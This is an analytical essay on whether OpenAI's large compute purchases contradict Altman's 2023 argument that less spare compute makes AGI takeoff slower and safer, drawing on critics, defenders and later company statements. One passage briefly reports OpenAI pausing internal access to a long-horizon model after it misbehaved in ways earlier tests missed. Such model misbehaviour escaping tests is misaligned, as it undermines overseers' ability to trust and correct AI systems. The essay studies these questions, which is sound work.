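In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the Obsolete essay, Logan Zoellner suggested that pushing all technology ahead makes the arrival of AGI safer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied with two thought experiments. If all the progress of the next century happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day, so some kinds of acceleration clearly make takeoff faster. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then picked up where they had left off, the speed of takeoff would not change, so delay alone does not make it faster.

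Anyone arguing for hurrying therefore has to name a bottleneck that will keep AI below dangerous levels for a long time, and recommend speeding up everything else. Byrnes thought that for people who expect AGI to come from today's methods, including Altman in 2023, the bottleneck was mostly the limited number of chips. They could hurry research and product releases without contradicting themselves, but they should want chip production to grow slowly. Zoellner conceded that he might have taken the idea of overhangs too far, though he still thought a long-lasting cap on training runs would be dangerous.

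Lovely and Byrnes were discussing a plan to build factories. OpenAI has since mostly rented computers, and many of the chips in them would probably have gone to someone else otherwise, so while chips are scarce, an order from OpenAI may add little to the world's total. The argument applies better over several years, because large advance orders give chip makers and their lenders a reason to expand production. It also applies to OpenAI's own position, since a lab with ten times the chips can use ten times as much hardware on a promising new system.

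In a later comment on the same page, Lovely wrote that the Obsolete essay had, unfortunately, "aged quite well", and pointed to the compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion that OpenAI had secured in 2025. He now counted the episode as an example of Altman being "not consistently candid", the phrase OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. This was harsher than the essay, which had allowed that Altman might simply have changed his mind.

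### Alexander's critique of the essay itself

Some of these objections are older than the chip plan. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil had promised to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. Even if the promise were detailed and well informed, readers would wonder who decides when that moment has come, and why the company means to keep pumping oil until then. Alexander thought OpenAI had similarly promised to do everything right at some indefinite later point, without apologizing for what it had done so far or planning to stop.

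Alexander granted that the comparison is partly unfair because every bit of warming does harm, while a weak chatbot may do none. But he argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by attracting money and talent to AI, so dangerous systems arrive sooner. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but he still worried that the date had moved closer.

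He also did not think OpenAI's case for gradual release supported its pace. A developer that wanted society to adjust step by step would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and it was expected to announce GPT-4 within months.

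Alexander had to guess at OpenAI's reasoning about overhang. He imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle and learn from, and another with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to handle. Safety researchers would want as long as possible between the two. If people do a lot of AI research beforehand, they will already have found the easy improvements in algorithms, and getting from the weaker system to the stronger one will take much bigger computers. If they do little, the weaker system could find those improvements itself and improve quickly without more hardware, perhaps before anyone noticed.

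This reasoning depends on Alexander's stated premise that compute "grows slowly and conspicuously". In his example, a developer that has just spent $100 million on computers will need a while to gather $1 billion. OpenAI's purchases have been conspicuous but not slow. By Friar's figures, the power its computers use rose 9.5-fold in two years, close to the tenfold step in that example. So the build-out challenges the overhang argument even in Alexander's sympathetic version.

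He was skeptical of it anyway. Using up time now to gain time later makes sense only if the later time materializes and is worth more than the time lost. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty to do with existing systems, and one said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The trade also required the companies racing in 2023 to start behaving responsibly once the stakes rose, and to use their lead for safety work when they could use it to release lucrative products.

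Alexander returned to overhang in *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* (2024), after the chip news. He estimated, very roughly, that each new GPT model cost about 30 times as much as the last, so GPT-7 would cost around $2 trillion and might need all the world's computers. He expected the necessary factories and power plants to take decades to build without one giant investment, and he preferred this slower pace because it left more time to prepare. Altman's old argument had relied on the same delay. If labs always build the best AI that existing chips allow, then at worst AI improves as fast as the chip supply, which normally grows slowly. Altman was now asking for money to increase that supply "in a giant leap". Alexander wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument were "feeling betrayed".

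### Critics of Stargate

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, applied the argument to Stargate in the month OpenAI announced it. In *Stargate AI-1* (2025) he reminded readers that Altman used to say AGI had to come soon because of a compute overhang, and added only, "Yes, well." He evidently thought the contradiction was obvious. That September, after the Nvidia deal, he wrote in *OpenAI Shows Us The Money* (2025) that overhang "used to be" a central argument for going ahead with AI, and that Altman often cited it.

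In the September post, Mowshowitz judged that, with deals of this size, physical limits were unlikely to constrain training runs, and that labs would train whatever made economic sense. He quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who expected training runs of 10 gigawatts and models probably 20 to 100 times larger than GPT-5. If they are right, the overhang argument can no longer rely on chip supply to slow AI development. But the post also quotes Altman complaining that the whole industry was short of compute and that OpenAI could not meet demand, which suggests that chip supply was still slowing it.

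Criticism from former OpenAI staff has been broader. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left the company, called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" a week after the Stargate announcement. Adler was objecting to the race in general, and his objection does not depend on what Altman wrote about overhang.

The same is true of *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), which responded to Altman's November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence with the remark, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Both make the wider complaint that labs like OpenAI are moving too fast for safety, but neither adds to the narrower claim about compute.

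### Broken promise, self-defeat or pretext

Critics often treat three accusations as one, though each needs different evidence: that OpenAI broke a promise, that its purchases defeat its own argument, and that the argument was never its real reason for hurrying.

The 2023 sentence on limits is hard to treat as a promise that OpenAI broke, because it gives no date and depends on other labs agreeing. The charge would be stronger if rivals had offered OpenAI an agreement on limits and it had refused, or if OpenAI had declared that the time for limits had come and then kept increasing its research compute. Lovely, Alexander and Mowshowitz do not allege that either happened.

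Alexander came closest to treating the essay as a promise, though cautiously. He wrote that OpenAI had added "things that look like commitments", and advised people to thank the company and hold it to them. He looked most closely at the charter clause on helping a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Even there, he asked who would judge the odds and which rivals would count. He wanted firmer triggers so that OpenAI could not change the terms later, and set himself a reminder to check after a year whether anything had come of it. He also quoted the sentence on compute growth, but took the passage around it mainly as a hint that OpenAI was becoming more open to outside safety tests.

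OpenAI made a more definite promise about compute in July 2023, when it said it would give safety research 20% of the capacity it had secured by then. According to a timeline quoted in *Stargate AI-1*, Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not done so, and Altman told five US senators that July that it would. Mowshowitz also expected safety researchers to get far less than 20% of the Stargate computers. Because the 2023 promise included a number, someone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the company kept it. But the promise concerned how OpenAI divides its compute, so the company could have kept it and still ordered every chip it has since ordered.

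The charge that the build-out is self-defeating depends on two claims: that OpenAI used the overhang argument, and that its purchases add to the compute someone could quickly turn to stronger AI once AGI arrives. It doesn't depend on OpenAI having made a promise or on Altman's motives. OpenAI's use of the argument is on record. Lovely, Byrnes and Alexander make a good case for the second claim as it applies to new chip factories. Their case is weaker on which chips count as "spare". They tend to count all new chips towards the overhang, but defenders reply that chips labs put to work at once add little.

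Even so, the critics' texts support this charge much better than the other two. Altman could answer it by saying, as Lovely invited him to, that he no longer believes the overhang argument. But in 2023 he used that argument to explain why building AGI soon was the cautious choice, and without it he would have only the claim that short timelines make coordination easier.

A critic would need to know what Altman believed in February 2023 to show that the argument was a pretext. Internal messages might settle it, and so might proof that he was already planning to expand the chip supply when he wrote that less spare compute was safer. So far critics have mostly offered suspicion. One commenter on the Obsolete essay compared Altman's talk of safety to "lip service".

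In 2023, Alexander considered that OpenAI might be an ordinary company making pleasant statements for ordinary reasons. He relayed a theory from the writer Brian Chau that a lab which calls its products dangerous is really advertising how powerful they are. He had also become wary of trusting people he liked after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had also written well about doing good. Still, he said he was trying to resist the cynical conclusion. A year later, in response to the $7 trillion plan, he wrote in *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* that OpenAI's concern for safety seemed real, but only where it did not slow the company's scaling up of AI.

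That explanation seems to fit better than pretext. Altman's note made the overhang argument in a single sentence, without numbers. He may well have believed the argument without relying on it much, then dropped it when it conflicted with the build-out.

The known timing doesn't rule this out. According to Lovely, early reports of Altman's chip plans in the Middle East came out after the board crisis of November 2023, which occurred nine months after the essay. Lovely suspected that the plans had added to the tension between Altman and the board. Toner and McCauley, who had reviewed drafts of the essay, were among the members who voted to remove him, but Lovely offered no direct evidence that the chip plans played a part.

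## The view that building early fits the 2023 reasoning

The fullest defense of OpenAI's haste is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), by Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz, who never worked at OpenAI. They tried to work out a good argument behind Altman's one-sentence note, and wanted to state it so well that he would recognize his own reasons in it. They had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and filled in many of the gaps themselves. Neither fully accepted the argument, though both found it stronger than they had expected.

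They wrote before the news of Altman's chip plans, so their argument is about how fast to develop AI. Applying it to data centers takes extra steps of reasoning, and most of the later disagreement is about those steps.

### Hadshar and Lintz's reconstruction

Hadshar and Lintz add the word "continuous" to Altman's "slow", because a takeoff could last for years and still contain sudden jumps. A jump is dangerous if existing safety methods and laws can't handle the AI that results. They also expect researchers to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, for example GPT-5 to help align GPT-6. That is more likely to work if the gap between generations is small.

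Like Altman, they argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. They also supply the argument about coordination that Altman left out. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading labs, all Western, and most took AI risk seriously. Later there might be more labs, some of them Chinese and some less cautious.

They thought it plausible that the compute overhang was lower in 2023 than it would be later, because a new computing technology or a sudden increase in money for chips might make the supply of compute jump. A ban on large training runs would also increase the overhang. They said in a note that all this might be wrong if the race intensified, presumably because labs that compete harder leave less compute unused.

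Hadshar and Lintz count a sudden increase in capital for compute as a threat to a slow takeoff, and a $500 billion data-center program looks a lot like such an increase. A defender of OpenAI could answer that the money is arriving in steps. OpenAI's power use roughly tripled in each of the two years to the end of 2025, which is very fast but isn't a single jump.

The next part of the argument is that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to something they can see, and ordinary people can get used to AI by using it. It could therefore make sense to reach AGI some months earlier in exchange for a longer takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz conclude that the leading lab in a race might do well to use up all the available overhang even if this brings AGI closer, especially if it brings AGI only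 a little closer or makes takeoff much longer. For a similar reason, releasing models could be safer than withholding them. If one lab withholds a model, another might release something comparable a little later, and the public would then see a bigger jump.

Finally, the argument holds only if this path is survivable. Hadshar and Lintz said they understood this part least, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is and neither of them had technical expertise. One reason they gave for optimism is that the leading labs could slow down together once tests revealed dangerous abilities. So the case for hurrying relies on a later slowdown, as Altman's essay did, and is considerably weaker without one.

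### Trading time now for time later

Suppose hurrying shortens the time before takeoff by *a* months and lengthens takeoff by *b* months, and each month during takeoff is worth *w* months before it. Hurrying is then worthwhile if *w* × *b* is greater than *a*.

Paul Christiano, who had reviewed drafts of Altman's essay, gave an example in a LessWrong comment. If the world loses a year now but gets six months back during takeoff, when time is twice as valuable, the loss and gain cancel out. Christiano thought this ratio, *w*, could be large. He guessed that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. If *w* is ten, hurrying is worthwhile as long as each lost year adds a little over five weeks to takeoff.

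But Christiano thought that faster progress had probably gone from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because labs would have made the easy improvements sooner and would by now be scaling up more slowly. Someone can therefore accept the idea of trading time now for time later and still think that OpenAI was making a bad trade by 2023.

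*b* is harder to estimate. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed that a six-month pause would mean losing about three months later. The reader reasoned that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress, so if research stopped and chips kept improving, about half the usual progress would accumulate during the pause. At that rate, *w* would have to be more than two for the pause to be a mistake. This is a rough guess, and it is about pausing research, which does not limit the supply of chips.

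The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* questions whether people should expect *b* to be large. Slowing down obviously causes delay, and it may also cause a faster rebound. The post argues that the rebound can sometimes outweigh the delay, but that people should assume otherwise until they have looked at the details. A pause would backfire only if the rebound were so fast that researchers had made less progress on alignment by the time they reached the same level of AI than they would have without the pause. That could happen, but Hadshar and Lintz do not show that it would.

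Another commenter on their post objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. The commenter argued that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, though a company can bring AGI somewhat closer. One of the two authors agreed that nobody can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff.

Another commenter replied that hurrying could still be the best bet, and illustrated this with made-up odds. In a world where takeoff is fast whatever anyone does and alignment is hard, hurrying might cut humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In a world where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, it might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% without it. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 50% figure, for which the commenter gave no evidence. If hurrying only raised the chance from 5% to 6%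 in the second world, the two policies would be equally good.

### The replies to Lovely

Logan Zoellner defended Altman's chip plan in the comments on Lovely's 2024 essay. He named three sources of AI progress: cheaper hardware, more spending and better algorithms. He considered cheaper hardware more or less inevitable. If governments banned large training runs while chips kept getting cheaper, he argued, AI would improve in a burst once the ban ended, and he thought this burst would be the most dangerous period. He also argued that steady progress would give researchers more time with nearly dangerous systems, when their work is most productive. He thought pausing just below the dangerous level would be even safer, but doubted that anyone could know where that level was.

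Steven Byrnes replied that this was an argument against pausing AI research, but Lovely's essay was about building chip factories. Zoellner had assumed that the hardware supply grows by itself, while Altman was trying to make it grow faster.

Byrnes also suspected that Zoellner was assuming a fixed end date for takeoff, in which case starting earlier would make takeoff longer. But more chips can also make takeoff end earlier. Suppose takeoff would otherwise run from 2030 to 2040, and extra chips move the start to 2029 and the end to 2034. Takeoff would then start a year earlier and last five years instead of ten. Zoellner denied assuming a fixed date, but never explained why new factories would move the start forward by more than the end.

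He argued instead that AGI would probably arrive gradually. On this view, which he took from Christiano, systems just short of AGI will already have an enormous economic effect, and people will invest trillions of dollars before AGI exists. If most people already have capable AI managing their money and defending their computers, the first AGI will find fewer weaknesses to exploit. Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, added that AI below human level might do 90% of the work of making robots, which would give people roughly ten times the resources to deal with any threat, including a rogue AI.

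These are decent arguments for spreading AI widely, which takes a lot of chips, but they don't show that more chips make takeoff slower. Heavy investment before AGI may be a sign of a slow takeoff without causing it. Byrnes pointed out that Zoellner had himself linked to Hadshar and Lintz, whose argument implies that takeoff will be faster if more chips exist.

Zoellner then softened his position. He called the $7 trillion plan largely aspirational and thought any part of it that was carried out would have happened anyway. If the United States were going to invest that much in AI, he would prefer that half go to research into controllable algorithms. But he still worried that if governments capped training runs at 10^26 operations for a decade or more, a rogue developer could easily build something far more powerful than anyone else had.

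A commenter who works on AI chips defended the chip plan in more technical terms, comparing it to a rocket with bigger engines. People can survive strong acceleration if it is steady, but a sudden jolt kills them. The commenter imagined a world in which investors ignored AI for 20 years while the cost of compute halved every two or three years. Compute would become 256 times cheaper, so $7 trillion worth would cost about $27 billion, and sooner or later someone would train a very powerful model on it. If new chips go straight into AI clusters, developers can find problems as they scale up. The commenter also thought that specialized AI chips might not be able to run a superintelligence with a very different design.

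Byrnes did not think specialization would help much. He argued that the owners of a new factory would make whatever sells, including more flexible chips. Even if they made only specialized ones, the owners of older factories would have a reason to make more of the other kinds, and a bigger industry would lower costs for everyone. He also rejected the comparison with ignoring AI for 20 years, because nobody was proposing that. He thought the useful comparison was between OpenAI with the chip plan and OpenAI without it.

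A commenter in the thread gave one more argument for building ahead of time. If new factories take about five years to produce chips and AGI is about five years away, investors who start now will get a gradual increase in supply. If they wait, they will rush to spend trillions once AGI exists. The commenter conceded that a fast enough increase is indistinguishable from a jump.

But this argument seems to undermine itself. If investors wait until AGI exists, the extra chips will arrive about five years later, and until then the first AGI systems will have only the old supply to run on. That delay is the kind of slow takeoff Altman hoped for in 2023, and building the factories early would shorten it. The same comment included an estimate that finding a design for superintelligence might take a thousand times as much hardware as AGI, so if AGI cost $100 billion, superintelligence would cost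 $100 trillion. That cost would slow takeoff only as long as chips stayed scarce and expensive.

### Using the chips that exist and paying for more

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing using the existing stock of compute with enlarging it. A lab uses the existing stock when it trains and releases the best models its chips allow. It enlarges the stock when it pays for chips, data centers or factories that nobody would otherwise have built. Hadshar and Lintz give a reason to use the existing stock but not to enlarge it, and they treat a jump in the supply of compute as a danger.

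A chip that trains a model this year can still run AGI next year, but a lab can use up the gap between the models it has and the models its chips could support. If the leading labs already train the largest models they can, none of them can jump ahead just by scaling up. The defense therefore works well for overhang in training. It works less well for the older sense of overhang, the danger that the first AGI could immediately run as a great many copies. Labs could still switch the chips that serve their customers to running those copies.

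Using the existing stock of chips also tends to enlarge it, because successful models attract money that pays for more chips. One LessWrong user asked people to stop appealing to compute overhang, since AI progress had "wildly accelerated chip manufacture". Another user agreed and pointed to attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants for nearby data centers. The objection is strongest against products as popular as ChatGPT. A lab that kept its models to itself would use its chips without bringing in nearly as much money for new ones.

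Zoellner's claim that the chips would exist anyway is the best defense of enlarging the stock. It fits the extra capacity at Abilene, which Microsoft took when OpenAI gave it up, but is much less plausible for the Ohio campus, where the developer is relying on OpenAI's 20-year lease. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post also doubted that hardware progress was inevitable. Chip-making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few companies or governments could slow it down for everyone, perhaps more easily than they could agree to slow down software.

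The other possible defense is that unused computing power doesn't build up if labs use new chips immediately. This may well prevent a sudden jump in training. But the same defense would justify any rate of growth as long as labs used the chips as they arrived, and in 2023 OpenAI thought the rate of growth might itself need a limit.

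## OpenAI's own later reasons for wanting more compute

OpenAI made the argument that Hadshar and Lintz reconstructed in a single sentence, but it has explained its purchases of computing capacity at much greater length. Since 2024 it has given five main reasons for them: cheap access for everyone, customers it cannot yet serve, competition with China, better models, and the revenue that more compute brings in. The company and its executives set these out most fully in five documents, from Altman's "The Intelligence Age" of September 2024 to an August 2026 post by Friar. None of these documents mentions a compute overhang.

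### Cheap access and unmet demand

Altman published "The Intelligence Age" nineteen months after the 2023 essay. He warned that without enough infrastructure AI would be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). To prevent this, he wanted to make compute cheap and abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips. By March 2026 he was saying he wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" and make it "too cheap to meter", according to Fortune (2026).

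This is the best argument for access, because it treats a shortage of compute as dangerous in itself. It is also in tension with the 2023 note, in which a shortage of spare compute would keep takeoff slow. Both could be true, since scarce chips might slow takeoff and also leave AI in the hands of whoever can pay the most. Someone who believed both would have to weigh one danger against the other, which Altman has not done in any of these documents.

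Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, came closer to a safety argument for access. They wrote that a future with widely distributed power is safer because more of the world can help build protections against the disruption AI causes, as societies built traffic laws and crash tests around the car. But a ChatGPT account lets a person use a model without controlling the chips, which stay in data centers that OpenAI rents, and OpenAI decides what runs on them.

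On 23 September 2025, the day after the Nvidia announcement, Altman argued in *Abundant Intelligence* that more compute was needed to meet demand. He imagined that 10 gigawatts might be enough either to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on Earth. With too little compute, someone would have to choose between them, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. That is 52 gigawatts a year, about as much as all the generating capacity the United States added in 2024.

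The cancer example is speculative, and Altman himself said "maybe", but the demand is real. OpenAI's weekly users grew from 400 million to 800 million in seven months of 2025, and the company counted more than a billion active users by July 2026. OpenAI creates some of this demand through its prices. Most of the 800 million paid nothing, and in July 2026 the company cut the price of one of its models by 80%.

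OpenAI can afford such cuts because AI keeps getting cheaper to run. The company estimated in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year. In August 2026, Friar explained why these savings don't reduce OpenAI's need for data centers. She cited the Jevons paradox, in which people who can use a resource more efficiently find more uses for it and consume more in total. She is probably right about AI so far. But if every gain in efficiency raises demand, OpenAI will never have enough compute, and her argument gives it no reason to stop at any particular size.

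The word "overhang" came back in 2026, but in the phrase "capability overhang", meaning the gap between AI's abilities and people's use of them. According to OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much compute as the typical user, and OpenAI would like more people to be like the power user. Days later George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's program for working with governments, applied the term to a gap between countries in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026).

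In both senses, an overhang is unused potential. But in the 2023 note OpenAI counted having less spare compute as an advantage, while closing the newer gap takes more compute, roughly seven times as much for each typical user who becomes a power user. The two may be linked, since people who already use AI heavily may be less surprised by the next model, but OpenAI did not make that connection.

### China, better models and revenue

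When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, the first benefit it listed was American leadership in AI, followed by hundreds of thousands of jobs and the security of the United States and its allies. In a policy paper that June, OpenAI (2025) described a contest between democratic AI and an autocratic version from China.

OpenAI gave this reason in most detail when it wrote about electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, according to OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025). OpenAI called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the US government to help build 100 gigawatts a year. It also cited an internal analysis in which the first $1 trillion spent on AI infrastructure adds more than 5% to American economic output over three years.

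Generating capacity is a poor measure of AI compute, since most of China's new power plants will run other things. Still, the argument about competition with China partly follows from OpenAI's earlier reasoning about safety. In the 2023 essay, Altman warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, as could a superintelligence that did not share human aims. Someone who takes the warning about autocratic regimes seriously has a reason to want the chips in America. It is harder to say how many chips would be enough, particularly if China responds to each American expansion with one of its own.

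OpenAI has said it wants more compute to develop better models as well as to serve customers. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman asked for inference compute to run the models and training compute "to keep making them better and better". The Stargate announcement called the project a critical step on the path to AGI.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave the fullest explanation of why better models need so much compute. He wrote that even new algorithms tend to come from people with access to a lot of it. OpenAI's leaders believed that getting far more compute was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI affects the world.

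That reason makes sense for one lab, but if every lab buys more chips to keep its influence, they all end up with more chips and about the same influence as before. Pachocki seems aware of this problem. He wrote that OpenAI is directing its research toward AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but added that he was not recommending a great acceleration as the right choice for researchers collectively.

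Revenue is mainly a means to the other goals. Altman called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". According to Friar, better models attract more customers, whose money funds the research and capacity that improve the models further. She included safety among the things that growth pays for, the only mention of safety in her August post.

A month earlier Friar had written that the aim was to have the right capacity at the right time "against credible demand", rather than to build as much as possible. Her concern was financial. The policy might also reassure someone worried about overhang, because a company that builds only for customers leaves few chips idle, but a lab can still move busy chips to other work. Friar also gave a small example of AI getting more out of existing hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models and cut the cost of serving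 them by 20%, so the same budget now serves about 25% more use.

### What "Our principles" keeps from 2023

Altman (2026) gave the most direct defense of the purchases in *Our principles*, published on 26 April. He conceded that some of what OpenAI does must "look weird", including "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and building data centers around the world. He attributed all of it to a belief in universal prosperity. In his view, if everyone has easy-to-use AI with a lot of compute behind it, people will find new ways to create value, above all through new science. He concluded that wide prosperity requires huge amounts of infrastructure and much lower costs.

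Universal prosperity is the third of five principles. Safety comes mostly under the fourth, "resilience", where Altman described society's defenses against new AI risks as an expansion of iterative deployment. He added that OpenAI also has to make the systems themselves safe. The principles retain much of the 2023 essay, but not the parts about takeoff and compute.

| What Altman wrote in 2023 | *Our principles*, April 2026 |
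|---|---|
| Release stronger models step by step and learn from each | Kept, as "one of the most important things we've figured out" |
| A gradual transition gives society time to adapt | Kept: society and technology change together, "and that requires time" |
| Leading labs will probably need to slow down together at critical moments | Kept in substance: OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and other labs to solve serious problems before going on |
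| A slower takeoff is easier to make safe | Left out |
| AGI is safer if it comes soon | Left out |
| Less spare compute makes for a slower takeoff | Left out |
| Labs may need to limit the growth of compute for new models | Left out |

Altman still argued for releasing models gradually, but he no longer explained what might stop AI from progressing gradually. He wrote that society needs time to absorb each level of capability, and that OpenAI must build enormous amounts of infrastructure. He did not discuss whether building it could shorten the time society has to adapt, although in 2023 he had thought the amount of spare compute affected this.

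The fifth principle is adaptability. Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and said he could imagine a period in which OpenAI gives people somewhat less power in exchange for more resilience. A short explanation of what became of the overhang argument would have fitted the spirit of this passage, although it would be a stretch to call the overhang note an operating principle, and OpenAI had stopped using the argument well before Altman made this promise.

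OpenAI still practices iterative deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and add monitoring, then restored limited access.

### Whether OpenAI has withdrawn the overhang claim

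A search found no statement by Altman or OpenAI withdrawing or revising the claim about compute overhang. Two statements from early 2025 come closest.

In January 2025, the month of the Stargate announcement, Altman reportedly said that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had before. Two years earlier, he had told Connie Loizos that he expected short timelines and a slow takeoff. His later remarks suggest a similar shift toward expecting faster progress. In June 2025, he wrote that if AI allows a decade of research to happen in a year or a month, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different", as quoted by the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025). In March 2026, he predicted that there could be more cognitive capacity inside data centers than outside them by late 2028.

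However, Altman's January 2025 remark was a forecast, while the 2023 claim was about cause and effect. He could expect a fast takeoff and still believe that spare compute would make it faster, which would make the overhang more worrying than before. The remark would undercut the claim only if he had come to think that takeoff will be fast regardless of the number of chips, for instance because better algorithms will be enough. It is unclear from the reported remark which he meant.

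The other candidate is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI arriving in a single, discontinuous moment and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The older view dated from the period of GPT-2, the 2019 model that OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse. Altman had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in February 2023, so the 2025 document doesn't revise the earlier reasoning on this point.

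Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in this document. He thought it subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, calls OpenAI's message about the pace of AGI confusing and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean.

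Progress can be continuous and still very fast. AI could pass through every level between human ability and superintelligence within a few months. OpenAI thought it was good for safety that models had become more useful "steadily over the years", and it seems to have expected this to continue. According to the 2023 note, whether progress stayed steady after AGI would depend partly on how much spare compute there was. If that was right, OpenAI's own purchases of compute could help end the steady progress, a possibility the 2025 document does not discuss.

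### The arguments that took its place

OpenAI appears to have stopped using the overhang rationale without ever criticizing it. Friar doesn't mention the rationale, but that is weak evidence, since nobody expects a finance chief to discuss takeoff speeds. Its absence from *Our principles*, the 2025 safety document and Pachocki's essay is stronger evidence, because all three discuss safety and the pace of AI.

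The five reasons for buying compute may not have replaced the overhang rationale. That rationale was an argument for reaching AGI early, and Altman never used it to justify buying chips. Some of the five are also as old as the overhang rationale. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that wider use of AI would do good and that broad access would decentralize power.

OpenAI did replace its safety argument for developing AI quickly. Pachocki now thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best of them to secure critical infrastructure. He expects that people will later need powerful and trustworthy AI to stop rogue agents and to invent protections against threats such as engineered pathogens.

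The defense argument fits the build-out far better than the overhang argument did, because the overhang argument favored moving quickly while chips were scarce, whereas the defense argument applies however many chips exist. It may even favor having more, since defenders will want at least as much compute as attackers. Its weakness is that the danger comes from strong AI, which OpenAI and its rivals are racing to build. Pachocki accepted that the need for defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

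None of these reasons shows that the worry behind the 2023 note was mistaken. Access, demand and revenue concern the usefulness of the chips. Those benefits could outweigh the danger of a faster takeoff, but OpenAI has not made that comparison in these documents. Competition with China matters for who owns the compute when AGI arrives, but has little bearing on how much compute there should be. The argument from defense is that protection justifies accepting faster progress.

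Pachocki takes the speed of AI progress seriously and thinks labs should slow down when they cannot show that their systems are safe. He expects confidence in monitoring, meaning people's ability to check what a model is doing and why, to become more and more of a bottleneck on progress. A lack of confidence slows only the labs that choose to act on it, whereas the limited chip supply in Altman's 2023 reasoning would have slowed every lab, whether or not it wanted to slow down.

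## Whether building more now makes a later jump larger or smaller

Much of the argument over OpenAI's consistency depends on the factual question of whether a lab that has built more computing capacity would make a bigger or smaller jump once AGI arrives. Critics focus on how many chips the lab could immediately use for stronger AI, while defenders focus on how little room it would have left to expand. Both sides can be partly right, because building early can both increase the number of chips and reduce the room to expand.

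### Redirected chips and room for growth

An invented example shows how the two quantities combine. Suppose AGI arrives at Lab A, which has 1 gigawatt of computers and uses 0.2 gigawatts for making models and the rest for serving customers. Because Lab A has built cautiously, its suppliers have plenty of unused capacity, and it can expand its computing power tenfold in a year. Lab B has built early and has 10 gigawatts, 2 of which it uses for making models, but its suppliers are near their limits, so it can expand only 1.5-fold in a year.

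| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab B, if it can still grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for making models when AGI arrives | 0.2 GW | 2 GW | 2 GW |
| After moving every chip to making models | 1 GW (5 times as much) | 10 GW (5 times) | 10 GW (5 times) |
| After a further year of growth | 10 GW (50 times) | 15 GW (7.5 times) | 100 GW (50 times) |

Both labs get a fivefold rise from moving their existing chips, because that rise depends only on the share of chips they were using for other things. The difference between their jumps comes entirely from the year of growth. Building early therefore makes the later jump smaller only if it uses up room for growth. If Lab B can still grow tenfold, it makes the same 50-fold jump as Lab A and ends up with ten times Lab A's compute. The strategy that Hadshar and Lintz reconstructed, of using up the available overhang before AGI, depends on the same condition.

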